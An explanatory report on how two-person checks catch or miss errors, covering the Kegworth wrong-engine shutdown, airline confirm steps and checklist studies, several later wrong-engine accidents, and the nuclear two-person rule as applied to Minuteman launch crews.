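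Other pilots had doubts about the engine display too. *Extracts from UK AAIB Report 4/90* (Ladkin, 1996) reproduces a survey of 120 pilots, more than 90 per cent of the UK pilots who had used the display. Most said it showed engine readings clearly, but 64 per cent of British Midland's pilots and 39 per cent of the others thought it did not draw attention effectively to rapid changes. The display was still unfamiliar, and the crash may have made British Midland's pilots more critical of it.

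In June 1989 two more 737-400s suffered broken fan blades while climbing, and both crews identified the damaged engine correctly. The captain of the first, a Dan-Air flight, glanced repeatedly at the main engine instruments but thought the two sides matched, so he identified the engine solely from its vibration gauge. The second crew, from British Midland, saw high vibration and a low, fluctuating fan speed on the right engine, and reduced it to idle. Neither crew was misled, as the Kegworth crew had been, by throttling back the good engine and hearing the damaged one become quieter. They were also flying five months after Kegworth, when pilots had far more reason to look at the vibration gauges.

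The aircraft's roll was another clue. In the 11 seconds before the first officer closed the right throttle, the aircraft rolled 16 degrees to the left, as it may do when the left engine loses thrust. The captain did not correct the roll, which suggests he had not recognised the loss of thrust.

Many passengers, and three cabin crew at the back, saw flames or sparks from the left engine. After the shutdown, the captain announced that there had been trouble with the right engine. Some passengers were puzzled, but none told the cabin crew. Trimble suggested that passengers expect a pilot to know more than they do, and that some may have thought the captain had misspoken. The three cabin crew said they had not heard him mention the right engine. They also had no reason to think that the pilots lacked information about the left one, and cabin crew generally avoid disturbing pilots during an emergency.

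Soon after the shutdown, the captain called the senior cabin crew member to the cockpit and asked whether there had been smoke in the cabin. The crew member said there had, and returned about a minute later to say that the passengers were panicking. They did not discuss which engine had been on fire in either conversation.

The checklists did not help the pilots bring this evidence together, because there was one drill for high vibration and another for smoke from the air conditioning, but none for both at once. Following the vibration drill would have led the pilots to check the vibration gauge, since they had to reduce thrust until the reading fell below 4 units. According to that drill, they did not need to shut down the engine. In the smoke drill, they would have turned off the right air supply first and checked whether the smoke stopped. If the smoke was already fading, this could have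 given them another reason to blame the right engine.

### Whether a safeguard could have stopped the shutdown

The investigators did not report testing how covers, interlocks or confirmation rules would have affected this accident. The judgments in this part are inferences from the facts they recorded.

A cover or detent on the start lever would almost certainly have made no difference, because the first officer meant to move it. Either would have delayed him by perhaps a second, and he had already had nearly two minutes to change his mind.

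An interlock that compared the engines might have blocked the right engine's shutdown lever. When the pilots shut that engine down, it was running normally at idle, while the left engine's vibration was at the top of the scale. But like any interlock on an engine's fuel, it would have needed an emergency override, and the pilots might well have used it because they thought they had an engine fire.

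A simpler interlock, which allowed the crew to shut down an engine only when its own vibration reading was high, would have been dangerous. In January 1990 another British Midland 737 flew through a flock of birds just after take-off. The birds severely damaged ten fan blades and the crew felt vibration, but both vibration gauges stayed low until the pilots reduced power. Tests later showed that this type of engine responds weakly to small imbalances at some of the fan speeds used for take-off. The interlock could have locked a damaged engine's lever in the "run" position just after take-off.

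A rule requiring only that two people be present and agree would not have helped either, because two qualified pilots were present and agreed. The first officer supplied the diagnosis, the captain accepted it and gave the order, and the first officer carried it out. The captain was relying on the first officer's reading of the instruments, so his agreement added little independent evidence. Rank does not seem to explain their agreement. The captain was far more experienced, but there was no sign on the voice recording that the first officer deferred to him unduly, and the two addressed each other by their first names.

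Naming the engine aloud would have been better practice, but probably not enough to prevent the error. It helps when one pilot means the left engine and the other reaches for the right, but at Kegworth both pilots meant the right engine. If the captain had said "Shut down the right engine," the first officer would have agreed, because that was his own diagnosis.

The pilots could have caught the error if the procedure had required one of them to ask for both engines' vibration readings before anyone moved a start lever. The correct answer, 5 on the left and less than 1 on the right, contradicted the plan to shut down the right engine. The left reading stayed at its maximum throughout the two minutes before the shutdown, so the pilots could have checked it at any point in that time. By the time the captain attempted his review, the reading had fallen and the same question would have been less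 useful.

Even this safeguard could have failed, because the captain distrusted vibration gauges and might have dismissed the reading. The wording would also have mattered. A pilot could answer "Is it the right engine?" from memory, but he would have to look at the panel if asked for two numbers.

The crew already had general instructions to be careful. Boeing's training taught pilots to examine all the cockpit indications and identify a problem before acting on it, and the airline's manual instructed captains to consider whether a shutdown was the safest course. Neither instruction specified which gauge to check or when. In the simulator, practically every engine problem had ended with a shutdown, and under stress the pilots did what they had practised.

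### The recommendations and what followed

The investigation produced 31 safety recommendations, most to the UK's Civil Aviation Authority. Many concerned the engines, or the seats, floors and luggage bins that failed in the impact. About a dozen dealt with what the pilots knew, saw or heard from others.

Trimble recommended teaching pilots how vibration gauges could help them identify a damaged engine. He also recommended that pilots without experience of electronic displays practise with them in a simulator before carrying passengers. Because no checklist can cover every combination of faults, he asked the authority to consider more simulator training in decision-making. British airline pilots did not then have to take such training.

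The investigators' main proposal for the displays was a feature that would draw attention to a vibration gauge at its maximum reading. They thought the crew would probably not have made the error if the gauges had included a visual warning. They also wanted manufacturers to test new displays with ordinary airline pilots, under normal and abnormal conditions, before regulators approved them. Finally, they recommended faster research into cameras that would let pilots see the outside of their aircraft; a view of the flames would probably have prevented the accident.

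The report recommended joint emergency exercises so that pilots would learn to ask what people in the cabin had seen, and cabin crew would learn to report it promptly. To address the interruptions and workload of the descent, it also proposed that controllers might offer a crew in an emergency its own radio frequency, and that pilots should practise reprogramming the flight computer for an unplanned landing.

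The investigators also asked Boeing to explain in its flight manuals what to do when vibration and smoke occurred together. But none of the 31 recommendations called for a cover or interlock on the start levers, or for both pilots to confirm they had the right engine before one of them moved its lever.

By the time the report appeared in August 1990, the double-failure checklist covered restarting either engine, and British Midland had given its pilots more practice with fan blade failures. Its simulators still could not reproduce heavy vibration and fumes together. US regulators limited the power of the affected engines in 1989, and later required dampers and redesigned blades to prevent the vibration that had cracked the blade in the Kegworth aircraft.

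The accident had less effect on cockpit rules. The FAA identifies no specific regulatory change that resulted from it, but links Kegworth, among other cases, to a wider effort to improve how crews respond to engine faults. That effort led to an industry study in 1998 and later to new training material.

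## Spoken confirmation between pilots

At Kegworth, the captain ordered a shutdown without naming an engine, and the first officer chose one. Airline procedures now include a confirm step at that point, which requires both pilots to agree on the control before either moves it. The step takes a few seconds and needs no extra equipment, but it relies on the second pilot actually checking.

One pilot, the pilot flying, steers the aircraft and controls its speed. The other, the pilot monitoring, usually handles the radio, reads the checklists, works many of the switches and watches what the first pilot does. A captain and first officer commonly swap these roles after each flight, although the captain stays in command throughout. Airlines used to call the second role "pilot not flying". Dismukes and Berman (2010) report in *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* that many changed the title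 after the FAA expanded its guidance on monitoring in 2003.

### Shutting down an engine with two pilots

If the left engine of a twin-engine Airbus fails during the climb, the pilot flying first steadies the aircraft. The crew leave the engine controls alone until they reach a safe height, often 400 feet or more. The monitoring pilot then reads the warning aloud, naming the engine, and both pilots look at the engine instruments.

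The pilot flying puts a hand on the left thrust lever and asks for confirmation. The monitoring pilot checks that it is the correct lever and says "confirm", and the pilot flying pulls it back to idle. They swap roles to cut off the engine's fuel. The monitoring pilot puts a hand on the left engine's master switch and asks "confirm?" The monitoring pilot moves the switch only after the pilot flying has looked at it and answered.

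*A340 ECAM Philosophy*, a set of training slides for a four-engine Airbus, gives this order: a pilot puts a hand on the control, asks for confirmation, waits for the other pilot to check and answer, and then acts. The pilot flying keeps control of the thrust levers because moving one can affect the aircraft's path. Both pilots must confirm any action on an engine master switch, on the controls for the units that measure airspeed and attitude, or on any guarded switch. A cover on an Airbus switch is therefore also a sign that the pilot needs the other pilot's confirmation before lifting it.

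Airbus crews can skip the confirmation on the ground because, in an emergency, the captain may be talking to controllers and cabin crew while deciding whether to evacuate, and because an engine stopped by mistake there will not cause a crash.

Boeing prints the word "Confirm" in the checklist line. On the 737, both pilots confirm before one of them moves a single engine's thrust lever or start lever, pulls a fire switch, or disconnects an engine's generator from its drive. Mechanics can reconnect the generator only on the ground. Airlines set some of the details. In *737NG Memory Items*, a discussion on a pilots' forum, one contributor says that the monitoring pilot moves the start lever at their airline, and that Boeing's instructions divide the work differently.

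Boeing leaves out the confirmation when the crew does not have to choose an engine. In the 737 checklist reproduced in *Loss of Thrust on Both Engines*, another forum discussion, the crew move both start levers to cutoff and back without confirming either. If one engine then overheats, or shows no rise in temperature within 30 seconds, they cut off that engine's fuel and try again, and the line for this step includes "Confirm". Boeing evidently wants the confirmation mainly to prevent wrong-target errors. The confirmation would not stop a crew who wrongly believed that both engines had failed.

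Airbus notes that pilots can confuse even controls that differ in shape and location. Resting a hand on the control before moving it helps prevent such slips. The pause interrupts the habitual movement and lets the other pilot see a hand on the wrong lever before the lever moves.

Crews usually have time for spoken confirmation. Airbus describes an A330 whose crew received a fire warning for the right engine 17 seconds after leaving the ground. The pilot flying set that engine's thrust lever to idle 51 seconds after the warning. The crew switched off the engine's fuel at 2 minutes 27 seconds and pressed the fire button 16 seconds later. A five-second confirmation would have added little to the total time.

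The question "confirm?" is ambiguous. It can mean "Is my hand on the lever we agreed on?" or "Is this the engine that has failed?" The other pilot can answer the first question by looking at the hand, which is enough to catch a slip, but must check the engine instruments to answer the second. If both pilots have already settled on the wrong engine, as at Kegworth, the other pilot can truthfully answer "confirm" to the first question without catching the mistake.

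### Confirm steps and checklists

A confirm step comes before an action, while most spoken checks on an ordinary flight come after one. In a paper on electronic checklists, Boorman (2001) distinguishes normal checklists, which crews use at set points on every flight, from non-normal ones for emergencies and faults.

For most normal checklists, a pilot first sets the controls from memory in a fixed sequence, called a flow. The crew then use challenge and response to check the most important items. Before landing, for example, the monitoring pilot reads "landing gear", and the pilot flying looks at the panel and answers "down, three green", meaning that three green lights show the wheels locked down. If a light is off, the crew can still fix the problem. Checking afterwards would be little use for a fuel switch just after take-off, because the engine would already have stopped.

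Crews mostly handle emergencies with a read-and-do list. One pilot reads an item, someone carries it out, and they go on to the next. The list keeps the actions in order and means the pilots don't have to remember them. But a printed list can refer only to the "affected engine", and the crew have to decide which one that is. The confirm step adds a check to the few lines where a wrong choice could be disastrous.

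In the early 1990s, Asaf Degani and Earl Wiener studied for NASA how airline crews used normal checklists. According to Dismukes and Berman's summary, crews combined several items in one challenge, skipped the flow and used the checklist as a read-and-do list instead, and failed to cross-check what the other pilot had set. Interruptions left some checklists unfinished. Pilots also looked at a wrongly set control and saw it as correct, which is the hardest of these errors for the other pilot to notice.

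Many airlines redesigned their checklists using Degani and Wiener's guidance. Nearly two decades later, Dismukes and Berman had the impression that the design had improved considerably, but they still found items that invited a partial check. One airline's checklist had the response "Checked and On" for the hydraulics, which was meant to make pilots look at both the gauges on the front panel and the switches overhead, but some looked only at the switches. The researchers suggested "Gauges checked and switches on", so that a pilot would have to mention both.

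### What an observer saw on 60 flights

Ben Berman, an airline pilot, sat behind the crew on 60 flights at three airlines to find out how often checks fail in ordinary flying. He noted every deviation from the airline's procedures that he could see, however small. Dismukes and Berman counted 899 deviations, an average of 15 per flight. Of these, 194 were in using checklists, 391 in monitoring and 314 in the primary work of flying and operating the aircraft.

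The pilots or someone else, such as an air traffic controller, corrected only 18 per cent of the errors. They corrected 35 per cent of those in the primary work, 14 per cent of those in checklists and 6 per cent of those in monitoring. Someone corrected one of the 113 cases in which a pilot left out a required verification, such as comparing the two altimeters or checking an altitude the other pilot had just entered.

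A skipped check is easy to miss because the aircraft usually behaves the same way without it. If the first officer enters the right altitude and the captain forgets to verify it, the autopilot still levels off correctly, so the captain gets no sign of the omission and may be slightly more likely to forget next time. By contrast, crews and controllers caught 25 of 33 failures in their coordination with each other, where a wrong or missing reply is more obvious.

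In 43 cases a pilot answered a checklist item without looking at it, answered before looking, or said it was correctly set when it was not. One first officer never looked up from the card to check the overhead panel. A captain answered "On" for an air supply that was off.

Dismukes and Berman offer two explanations for why a spoken check can fail. A pilot who set the control a minute earlier may answer from memory, and can confuse that memory with one from a previous flight. Or the pilot may look at the control but see what they expect from hundreds of earlier flights, especially if the glance is very short. They note that a person needs about 300 milliseconds to take in what a display shows. Neither pilot would necessarily notice the failure, because the answer would sound the same as one based on a proper check.

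Monitoring captains responded to 27.9 per cent of the first officer's deviations, but monitoring first officers responded to only 12.1 per cent of the captain's. Berman couldn't tell whether the first officers had noticed fewer deviations or kept quiet about more of them. In earlier simulator research that the two authors cite, captains tended to correct the other pilot with commands, while first officers tended to hint.

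These figures can make airline crews look more careless than they are. One airline's checklists contained 197 challenges and responses, each of which a pilot could get wrong in several ways, so the deviation rate per opportunity was probably well under 1 per cent. In a sample of 31 of the flights, 89 per cent of the deviations had no visible effect beyond weakening a safeguard. Other researchers recorded higher rates of correction, 36 per cent on airline flights and 63 per cent in a simulator, perhaps partly because they did not count such minor lapses. Berman was the only observer, and often had to use the direction of pilots' heads to judge where they were looking.

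None of the 60 flights involved a sudden emergency, so the study does not give a failure rate for confirming an engine shutdown. An alarm might make a pilot look more carefully, or hurry. But a crew used to answering from memory on routine flights has probably had little practice at checking first.

Some crews used checks that were harder to fake. During the checklist after engine start, one first officer pointed to each item on the overhead panel while calling it out, which drew both pilots' attention to the switch. On another flight, a first officer entered a change and paused, and the captain used the pause to read the screen. They did the same for every later change that needed activating. Some airlines use "point and shoot", in which one pilot points at a newly selected altitude and the other confirms it aloud, sometimes pointing as well.

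### Errors that nobody challenged

Accident records show what can happen when the second pilot misses something important. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates airline accidents in the United States, reviewed 37 events from 1978 to 1990 in *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994). It had investigated all of them in depth and attributed each at least partly to the crew.

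The NTSB identified 302 errors in these accidents. Seventy were failures to monitor or challenge another crew member's error, and 31 of the 37 accidents included at least one such failure. In 53 of the 70, the uncorrected error was one the board had named as a cause of the accident. In 19 accidents, the failure to challenge followed the last causal error, at a point that was often the crew's final chance to avoid the crash.

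Errors in tactical decisions, such as continuing an approach that the crew should have abandoned, made up 22 per cent of the primary errors but 40 per cent of those that went unchallenged. Most of these involved a captain failing to act. It is harder for a first officer to say exactly when a captain's plan has become a mistake than to point out a switch in the wrong position.

The captain was flying in more than 80 per cent of the accidents, compared with about half of all flights. The NTSB drew no firm conclusion from this, but it cited a NASA simulator experiment in which captains took longer to decide to shut down a malfunctioning engine when they were flying the aircraft themselves. Captains may do better to let the first officer fly while they diagnose a difficult fault.

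The board chose these accidents because the crews had made errors, so its figures can't show how often a second pilot prevents an accident. When a first officer says "wrong engine" and the captain lets go of the lever, there is usually no accident to investigate. The records also rarely showed whether a pilot who said nothing had noticed the error.

The NTSB also found six take-off accidents in which the crew had omitted a checklist or performed it badly while taxiing. Two of those crews tried to take off without extending the flaps. The board believed that better printing alone would not have been enough. It quoted Degani and Wiener, who called the layout of a paper checklist "only the outer shell of the problem" and said the core lay in the checklist's design concepts and the social reasons pilots misuse it.

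### The 1998 study of engine malfunctions

In December 1994 a Jetstream 31, a small twin-propeller airliner, crashed near Raleigh-Durham in North Carolina, killing 15 passengers and both pilots. The NTSB concluded that the pilot had wrongly assumed an engine had failed and then handled the aircraft badly. The FAA asked the aerospace industry to look for similar cases. In response, the American and European manufacturers' associations, AIA and AECMA, worked with regulators, airlines and pilots to produce *Propulsion System Malfunction Plus Inappropriate Crew Response* (1998).

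The group collected cases in which one engine had a fault that the crew should have been able to handle. It found 79 such events in large jets between 1959 and 1996, and 34 of them were accidents. Crews shut down a good engine in 23 events and throttled one back in four more. Only two of those 27 events ended in an accident, so most crews who chose the wrong engine had enough height, time or remaining power to recover.

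Loud bangs and vibration were often the first signs of an engine malfunction. Compressor surges, like the one that began the Kegworth flight's emergency, accounted for 63 per cent of the malfunctions. Pilots rarely experienced surges in training, because simulators usually represented an engine failure as a quick, quiet loss of thrust. Engines had also become so reliable that many pilots would never experience a real failure.

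The human factors specialists found 218 errors of thought or action in the 79 jet events. Crews made 37 per cent of these errors, the largest share, while interpreting what was happening, and 33 per cent while carrying out the response. In 22 events, crews reacted to one or two striking cues without putting the rest of the evidence together, and in seven of these they acted on the wrong engine.

Slips or forgotten steps also occurred in 18 events, including some where a pilot accidentally moved a control for a healthy engine. The specialists thought training would do little to eliminate these errors and recommended designs that prevent or tolerate them. A confirm step can catch such a slip if the other pilot watches the first pilot's hand. To catch an error of interpretation, the second pilot must also reconsider the evidence. In 21 events the crew coordinated their actions poorly or not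 at all, so there was often no effective second check.

There was much less evidence on propeller aircraft, because few carried flight data recorders. Of 75 events, AIA/AECMA identified 13 in which the crew shut down an engine, and in six of these they shut down the wrong one. Three of the six happened in training, after an instructor had deliberately throttled back the other engine, so knowing that a failure was coming did not reliably help the student choose correctly.

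Propeller crews also have a stronger reason to hurry than jet crews, because a propeller on a failed engine can create a lot of drag until the pilots feather it, turning its blades edge-on to the air. Very few jet engine failures need such a quick response. The group worried that pilots moving from propellers to jets kept the habit of shutting engines down quickly, and recommended that jet training emphasise deliberate action.

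The study classified past events, often from brief records, and had no matching set of failures that crews had handled well, so it couldn't estimate how much a confirm step reduces the risk. It also found no clear evidence linking the quality of engine warnings to the chance of a wrong response.

Industry groups later acted on some of the recommendations. ATA/FAA's *Turbofan Engine Malfunction Recognition and Response* (2009) describes new training texts and videos, and a package to make simulated engine faults more realistic. But in a review of the most severe engine events from 2001 to 2012, the FAA reports that crew responses to malfunctions were still among the main operational risks, particularly outside the major US airlines, and that events from 2013 to 2016 looked similar.

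### TransAsia 235

On 4 February 2015 a TransAsia Airways ATR 72, a twin-propeller airliner, took off from Taipei with 58 people on board. At about 1,200 feet, a faulty electrical connection caused the automatic system to feather the right propeller. The right engine's core was still running but no longer produced useful thrust. The display showed a failure warning for engine 2, the right engine.

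Within about five seconds, the pilot flying said he would pull back the throttle for engine 1. The monitoring pilot told him to wait and cross-check. According to the final report by Taiwan's Aviation Safety Council, the pilot flying had already begun to move that throttle.

The monitoring pilot then read the indications and announced that engine 2 had failed. The pilot flying acknowledged this but did not restore power to engine 1. Soon afterwards a stall warning sounded, and he called for engine 1 to be shut off. The crew cut its fuel 46 seconds after the first warning. They recognised the error too late to regain enough power, and the aircraft hit a road viaduct and fell into the Keelung River, killing 43 people.

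The council found that the crew had not followed the airline's procedure for identifying the failed engine. One pilot asked for a cross-check and later correctly named engine 2, so the confirm step had in a sense begun. But the other pilot was already moving the wrong lever, and he did not put it back when he heard "engine 2". The crew then cut off the fuel without checking that the engine they were shutting down was the one they had just named.

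Both pilots were captains, and the pilot monitoring spoke up early, so this was not simply a case of a junior officer staying silent. The procedure needed a firmer rule for how to respond, such as immediately returning the lever to its previous position whenever the other pilot said "wait".

### Transair 810

The crew of Transair 810 stopped using their good engine, though they never shut it down. On 2 July 2021, the two pilots took off from Honolulu at night in a Boeing 737-200 cargo aircraft, and the right engine lost thrust shortly afterwards. They levelled off at about 2,000 feet and reduced thrust on both engines.

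The captain, who had taken over flying, asked the first officer to check the engine readings. The first officer said that the left engine had failed, and the captain accepted this without checking it. The crew then kept the healthy left engine near idle and relied on the damaged right one. It could not keep the aircraft in the air, and the two pilots ditched in the sea about 12 minutes after take-off and survived.

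US investigators concluded that the plane ditched because the crew misidentified the damaged engine and relied on that engine alone. They also cited poor coordination, high workload and stress. The crew did not complete the engine failure checklist, in which both pilots should have confirmed the affected engine's thrust lever before closing it.

Reducing power on both engines together had made the diagnosis harder. A damaged engine's readings tend to differ clearly from a healthy one's when both are at similar high power settings, but the difference can be small near idle. Moving both levers also meant the pilots didn't have to identify the faulty engine before much of the difference in readings disappeared.

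For most of the flight, the crew could have reversed their error by pushing the left thrust lever forward, which would have restored power. The right engine ran hot and the aircraft kept sinking, yet neither pilot checked whether the left engine had actually failed. Pilots complete a confirm step only once, when they act. If they get it wrong, they need a second check, such as a planned review of both engines whenever the aircraft performs worse than expected.

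### Jeju Air 2216

On 29 December 2024 a Jeju Air Boeing 737-800 struck birds while approaching Muan in South Korea. It later landed with its wheels up, overran the runway and hit a concrete structure, killing 179 of the 181 people aboard. Investigators found duck remains in both engines. The flight recorders had stopped about four minutes before the crash.

In July 2025 the investigators told victims' families that the crew had shut down the left engine after the bird strike, although the right engine was more badly damaged. They cancelled a public announcement after the families objected. The investigation was still open, and the investigators had not released a full cockpit transcript or established why the pilots chose the left engine.

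The case may be another wrong-engine shutdown, but the damage alone is not enough to tell. Both engines had taken in birds, and the engine that looks less damaged in the wreckage may have given more alarming signs in flight. It is also unclear whether the pilots confirmed the control aloud or what either of them had looked at.

### What an answer has to contain

A pilot who hears the reply "confirm" learns very little about what the other pilot has checked. The reply is the same whether that pilot has studied the instruments, has watched only the hand on the lever, or is busy with the radio and wants to be helpful. A better reply would have to be different if the crew had chosen the wrong engine.

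Naming the engine is the easiest way to improve spoken confirmation. If the pilot with a hand on the left switch says "engine 1" and the other says "engine 2", they discover the disagreement before anyone moves a switch. The second pilot should identify the engine independently rather than repeat what the first said. Otherwise, the second pilot can end up confirming the first's slip of the tongue.

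The answer should also require the pilot to look at the panel, as a request for both vibration readings would have at Kegworth. The pilot should say "Engine 1, no fan speed; engine 2 normal" rather than "engine 1, confirm". Dismukes and Berman similarly suggest that a monitoring pilot call out "20 knots fast" during a poor approach. This gives the other pilot something specific to correct and may be easier for a first officer to say than a general criticism.

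A wrong gauge or misleading warning can still fool two pilots who read the same display. If the engines have similar readings, the panel may not show which one is faulty. The pilots can sometimes use other evidence, such as which way the aircraft is turning or what the cabin crew can see from the windows.

The pilot with a hand on the control must stop unless the other pilot clearly agrees. Some captains make it easier to object by telling the first officer before departure that they expect to make errors and want to hear about them. The second pilot must also be free to answer "I can't tell". On a jet, the crew can usually leave both engines running while they look again.

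## The two-person rule for nuclear weapons

The two-person rule forbids anyone to work on a nuclear weapon alone. It guards against people who want to do harm or whose judgment has failed, as well as those who make honest errors. Airlines, by contrast, design their confirmation steps for two pilots who both want to land safely.

The US Air Force calls this the two-person concept, and older accounts call it the two-man rule. The current version is in the Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020), an instruction last amended in April 2022. ("Surety" is the military's word for safety, security and control together.) The instruction replaced the Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013), which some accounts still quote. The 2020 instruction was in force in February 2026, when Spangdahlem Air Base, a US base in Germany, issued its own *Nuclear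 Surety Standards* (2026). These local rules require the base's units to comply with the instruction's chapter on the two-person concept.

The Air Force now states a slightly more modest aim for the rule than it did in 2013. The aim then was "to make sure" that a lone person could not perform an incorrect act or an unauthorised procedure. The current aim is to "minimize and detect opportunities" for such an act or procedure. The newer wording is probably more accurate, since two people can miss the same error or conspire.

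### What counts as two people

A two-person team consists of at least two people whom the commander has authorised. Each must be certified as reliable, have completed nuclear surety training, and be assigned to the task. Each must also know the task's safety and security requirements and be able to promptly detect an incorrect act or unauthorised procedure.

For example, a clerk with an excellent record could not be the second person while a technician replaces a part in a missile. The clerk would see the technician connect a cable but would not know whether it was the right one, so the technician would in effect be working alone. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) applies the same test to all the armed services. It requires both people to be able to detect errors in the task they are doing, so someone may qualify as the second person for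 one job but not for another.

A member of a nuclear team who sees an incorrect or unauthorised act must also take immediate steps to stop it, and then report it. Speaking up, as the monitoring pilot on TransAsia 235 did, may not be enough.

The rule applies in areas called no-lone zones, where at least two authorised people must be present during any task. An unqualified person, such as an outside electrician, may enter to do a specific job only if a two-person team escorts them. The guard who controls the entrance can't count as one of the two people inside.

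A violation occurs when a lone person in such a zone has had the opportunity to tamper with a weapon or a critical component, even if nobody can show that the person touched either. Briefly losing sight of a colleague is not a violation if the colleague could not have reached either. The Air Force gives the example of two people staying on watch while a third uses a lavatory inside the zone.

### Reliability certification

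Two people can defeat the two-person rule by colluding. The Defense Department tries to make this unlikely by screening everyone who handles nuclear weapons, controls access to them, or has access to the sealed codes that authenticate orders. Screeners consider factors such as medical history, drinking, drug use and conduct, and a commander can suspend someone whose reliability is in doubt. The department's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) requires continuous evaluation because a person's reliability can change over time.

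Some restrictions on teams still apply after screening. Two people who both hold only interim certification may not form a team. Anyone who has learned the secret details of how someone could deliberately set off a weapon may not join a team with access to one. A person with both the knowledge and the access would need less help to set it off.

Screening matters most where a second person can't be present, so the Air Force forbids pilots with interim certification to fly single-seat aircraft that carry nuclear weapons.

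### Exceptions

The Air Force allows personnel to depart from the rule in an emergency that immediately threatens people's safety or a weapon's security. If fire breaks out in a maintenance bay and one technician collapses, the other doesn't have to wait for a qualified partner before making the weapon safe. The unit must report the event afterwards. War exercises don't count as emergencies, so a unit can't drop the rule to practise working fast.

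The safety rules for a particular weapon may also allow exceptions to the two-person rule. In one arrangement for missile sites, a single qualified person may watch a door during maintenance, but two locks secure the entrance and nobody is allowed to know both combinations, so opening both still takes two people.

Under the Defense Department's manual, people may generally depart from safety rules in an emergency, but they may never use a nuclear weapon without a valid, authenticated order. This prohibition also applies in wartime.

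### How the rule began

In the 1950s the United States moved many nuclear weapons to bases around the world and gave military officers more control over them. The political scientist Fred Iklé studied what could go wrong while at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force. In *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation* (1958), he proposed locks on the weapons themselves and wider use of sensors that keep a warhead from firing unless it has gone through the conditions of a real launch or drop.

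Iklé later recalled that American nuclear weapons had no safety locks until 1957, and that a single airman might sometimes have had access to a weapon. Isegoria's *Nuclear Explosion* (2005) reproduces this account, in which he says the study also recommended that two people always be in charge of critical controls. General Curtis LeMay heard of the work and ordered the Air Force to carry out every recommendation.

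This is the recollection of the person who made the recommendations, and other people were working on the same problem at the time. But the dates fit those in the encyclopedia article *Nuclear War, Prevention of Accidental*, which says the two-man rule was introduced in the late 1950s to reduce the risk that a single deranged officer would fire a weapon. Most weapons did not have coded locks until 1962.

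The Minuteman missile raised the problem again, because two officers would control ten missiles from a distance. The *Fletcher Committee Report* (2016) includes terms of reference, dated 26 July 1961, for a study group on Minuteman's flexibility and safety. Within three weeks, a programme manager had sent Boeing a technical directive on protection against unauthorised launch.

The Defense Department adopted its basic standards for nuclear surety in 1960 and left them largely unchanged until December 2024. It then revised them to cover digital threats, as it announced in *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards*. One standard now requires measures against unauthorised actions "by physical or digital means". A colleague who would see a technician touch the wrong cable may not be able to see what a line of software does.

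### A Minuteman launch order

A Minuteman III missile stands in an uncrewed underground silo, and two officers monitor it from a buried launch control centre several miles away. Each squadron has five of these centres and 50 silos. Nobody can recall a missile once it has left its silo, so every check has to come before launch.

The order arrives as a coded message. Both officers write it down and decode it, then compare their results. If one has misheard a character, the two versions differ. This exposes copying mistakes, much as naming the engine aloud exposes a pilot's slip of the hand.

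The officers then need proof that the order is genuine. They open a steel container with two locks, and each officer can open only one of them. The container holds sealed authenticators, cards that carry secret characters. The officers break open the card that the message specifies and compare its characters with those in the message. If the characters match, the message came from someone with access to the matching codes.

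The authenticator protects against orders forged by an outsider or invented by an officer. The two locks stop an officer acting alone from taking out a card to see what a valid order would contain. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023) require both officers to authenticate the order before either begins a command to enable or launch a missile.

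The officers next send an enabling command, which contains a code and prepares the missiles to accept a launch command. Finally, each officer puts a key in a switch, and they turn the keys together. The switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. Wellerstein (2018), in *Two-man rule*, cites a description of this arrangement on the Titan II, an older missile, and Minuteman control centres use the same principle. The distance stops a lone officer who has obtained both keys, but not one who persuades or threatens the other into turning a key.

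The second launch control centre guards against that possibility. A command from one centre normally counts as a single vote, and the missiles launch promptly only when another centre sends the same command. Two corrupt officers in one centre would need the help of two more officers some miles away, whom they can't threaten with a gun. Requiring two votes also protects against an equipment fault that sends a launch command from one centre.

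However, a single vote starts a timer, and if no other centre cancels the command before the time runs out, the missile can launch on that one vote. Without this rule, an enemy could disable all 50 missiles by destroying four of the five centres. The Air Force sets the timer to at least 30 minutes so that the other crews have time to notice the command and block it. Crews who see signs of an unauthorised launch command must start blocking it immediately.

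The 30 minutes are useful only if another crew is watching, so the rules normally require at least two centres to monitor each missile and be able to block its launch. If only one centre can do this, its launch panel must normally hold only the code for blocking a launch, so that its crew can't start one, and both officers there must stay awake.

At high levels of alert, commanders can restore a lone centre's ability to launch by sending a second crew to join the first. At least two of the four officers must be awake, and both crews must authenticate the order. The second crew brings the number of people back to four, but they all share one room and the same equipment, and they can influence one another.

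### When one officer may sleep

Officers on a long shift need rest, so one of the two may sleep while the authenticators are locked away, the blast door is secure and the equipment is working normally. The sleeping officer is present but can't detect anything, so during that time the Air Force relies on locks, the other control centres, and numbered seals that show whether someone has opened a panel. A two-person team inspects the seals at each change of crew.

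Both officers must be awake and able to detect an unauthorised act if someone unlocks the container while authenticators are inside, the blast door is not secure, someone may have compromised a code, or the seals on a critical panel are broken or in doubt. The same rule applies when a visitor is in the capsule, except for a few senior commanders who meet extra conditions. In each case, someone could do harm before a sleeping colleague could wake up and understand what was happening.

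### What the crew cannot check

The launch crew checks that an order is authentic but has no way to check whether it is wise. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, an Air Force officer in training for Minuteman duty, asked how a crew could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course and later discharged him.

Hering's question was fair, but a launch officer has little basis for answering it. The officer receives a short coded message and no intelligence reports. If each crew judged the president's reasons for itself, some would refuse lawful orders, and an enemy might expect them to. The Air Force therefore chooses people who will carry out an authentic order, and leaves judgment about the order to those who give it.

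The crew can't check the choice of target either. For safety design, the Air Force's 2020 instruction treats targeting data as valid once it arrives through the national command channels. The equipment must then protect the data from tampering. If a planner had entered the coordinates of the wrong site, the order would still pass authentication, both officers would turn their keys correctly, and the missile would go to the wrong place. Like the Kegworth pilots, the officers would be agreeing on an action based on someone's earlier mistake.

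### The president's sole authority

The two-person rule applies to handling the bomb, carrying the codes and turning the keys, but not to the decision to use nuclear weapons, which the president makes alone. The Defense Department's 2024 instruction calls the president "the sole authority for the employment of U.S. nuclear weapons." A president would normally consult the defence secretary and senior commanders, but does not need their consent. The officers who receive the order at the Pentagon confirm the president's identity with a code, which is another check of authenticity.

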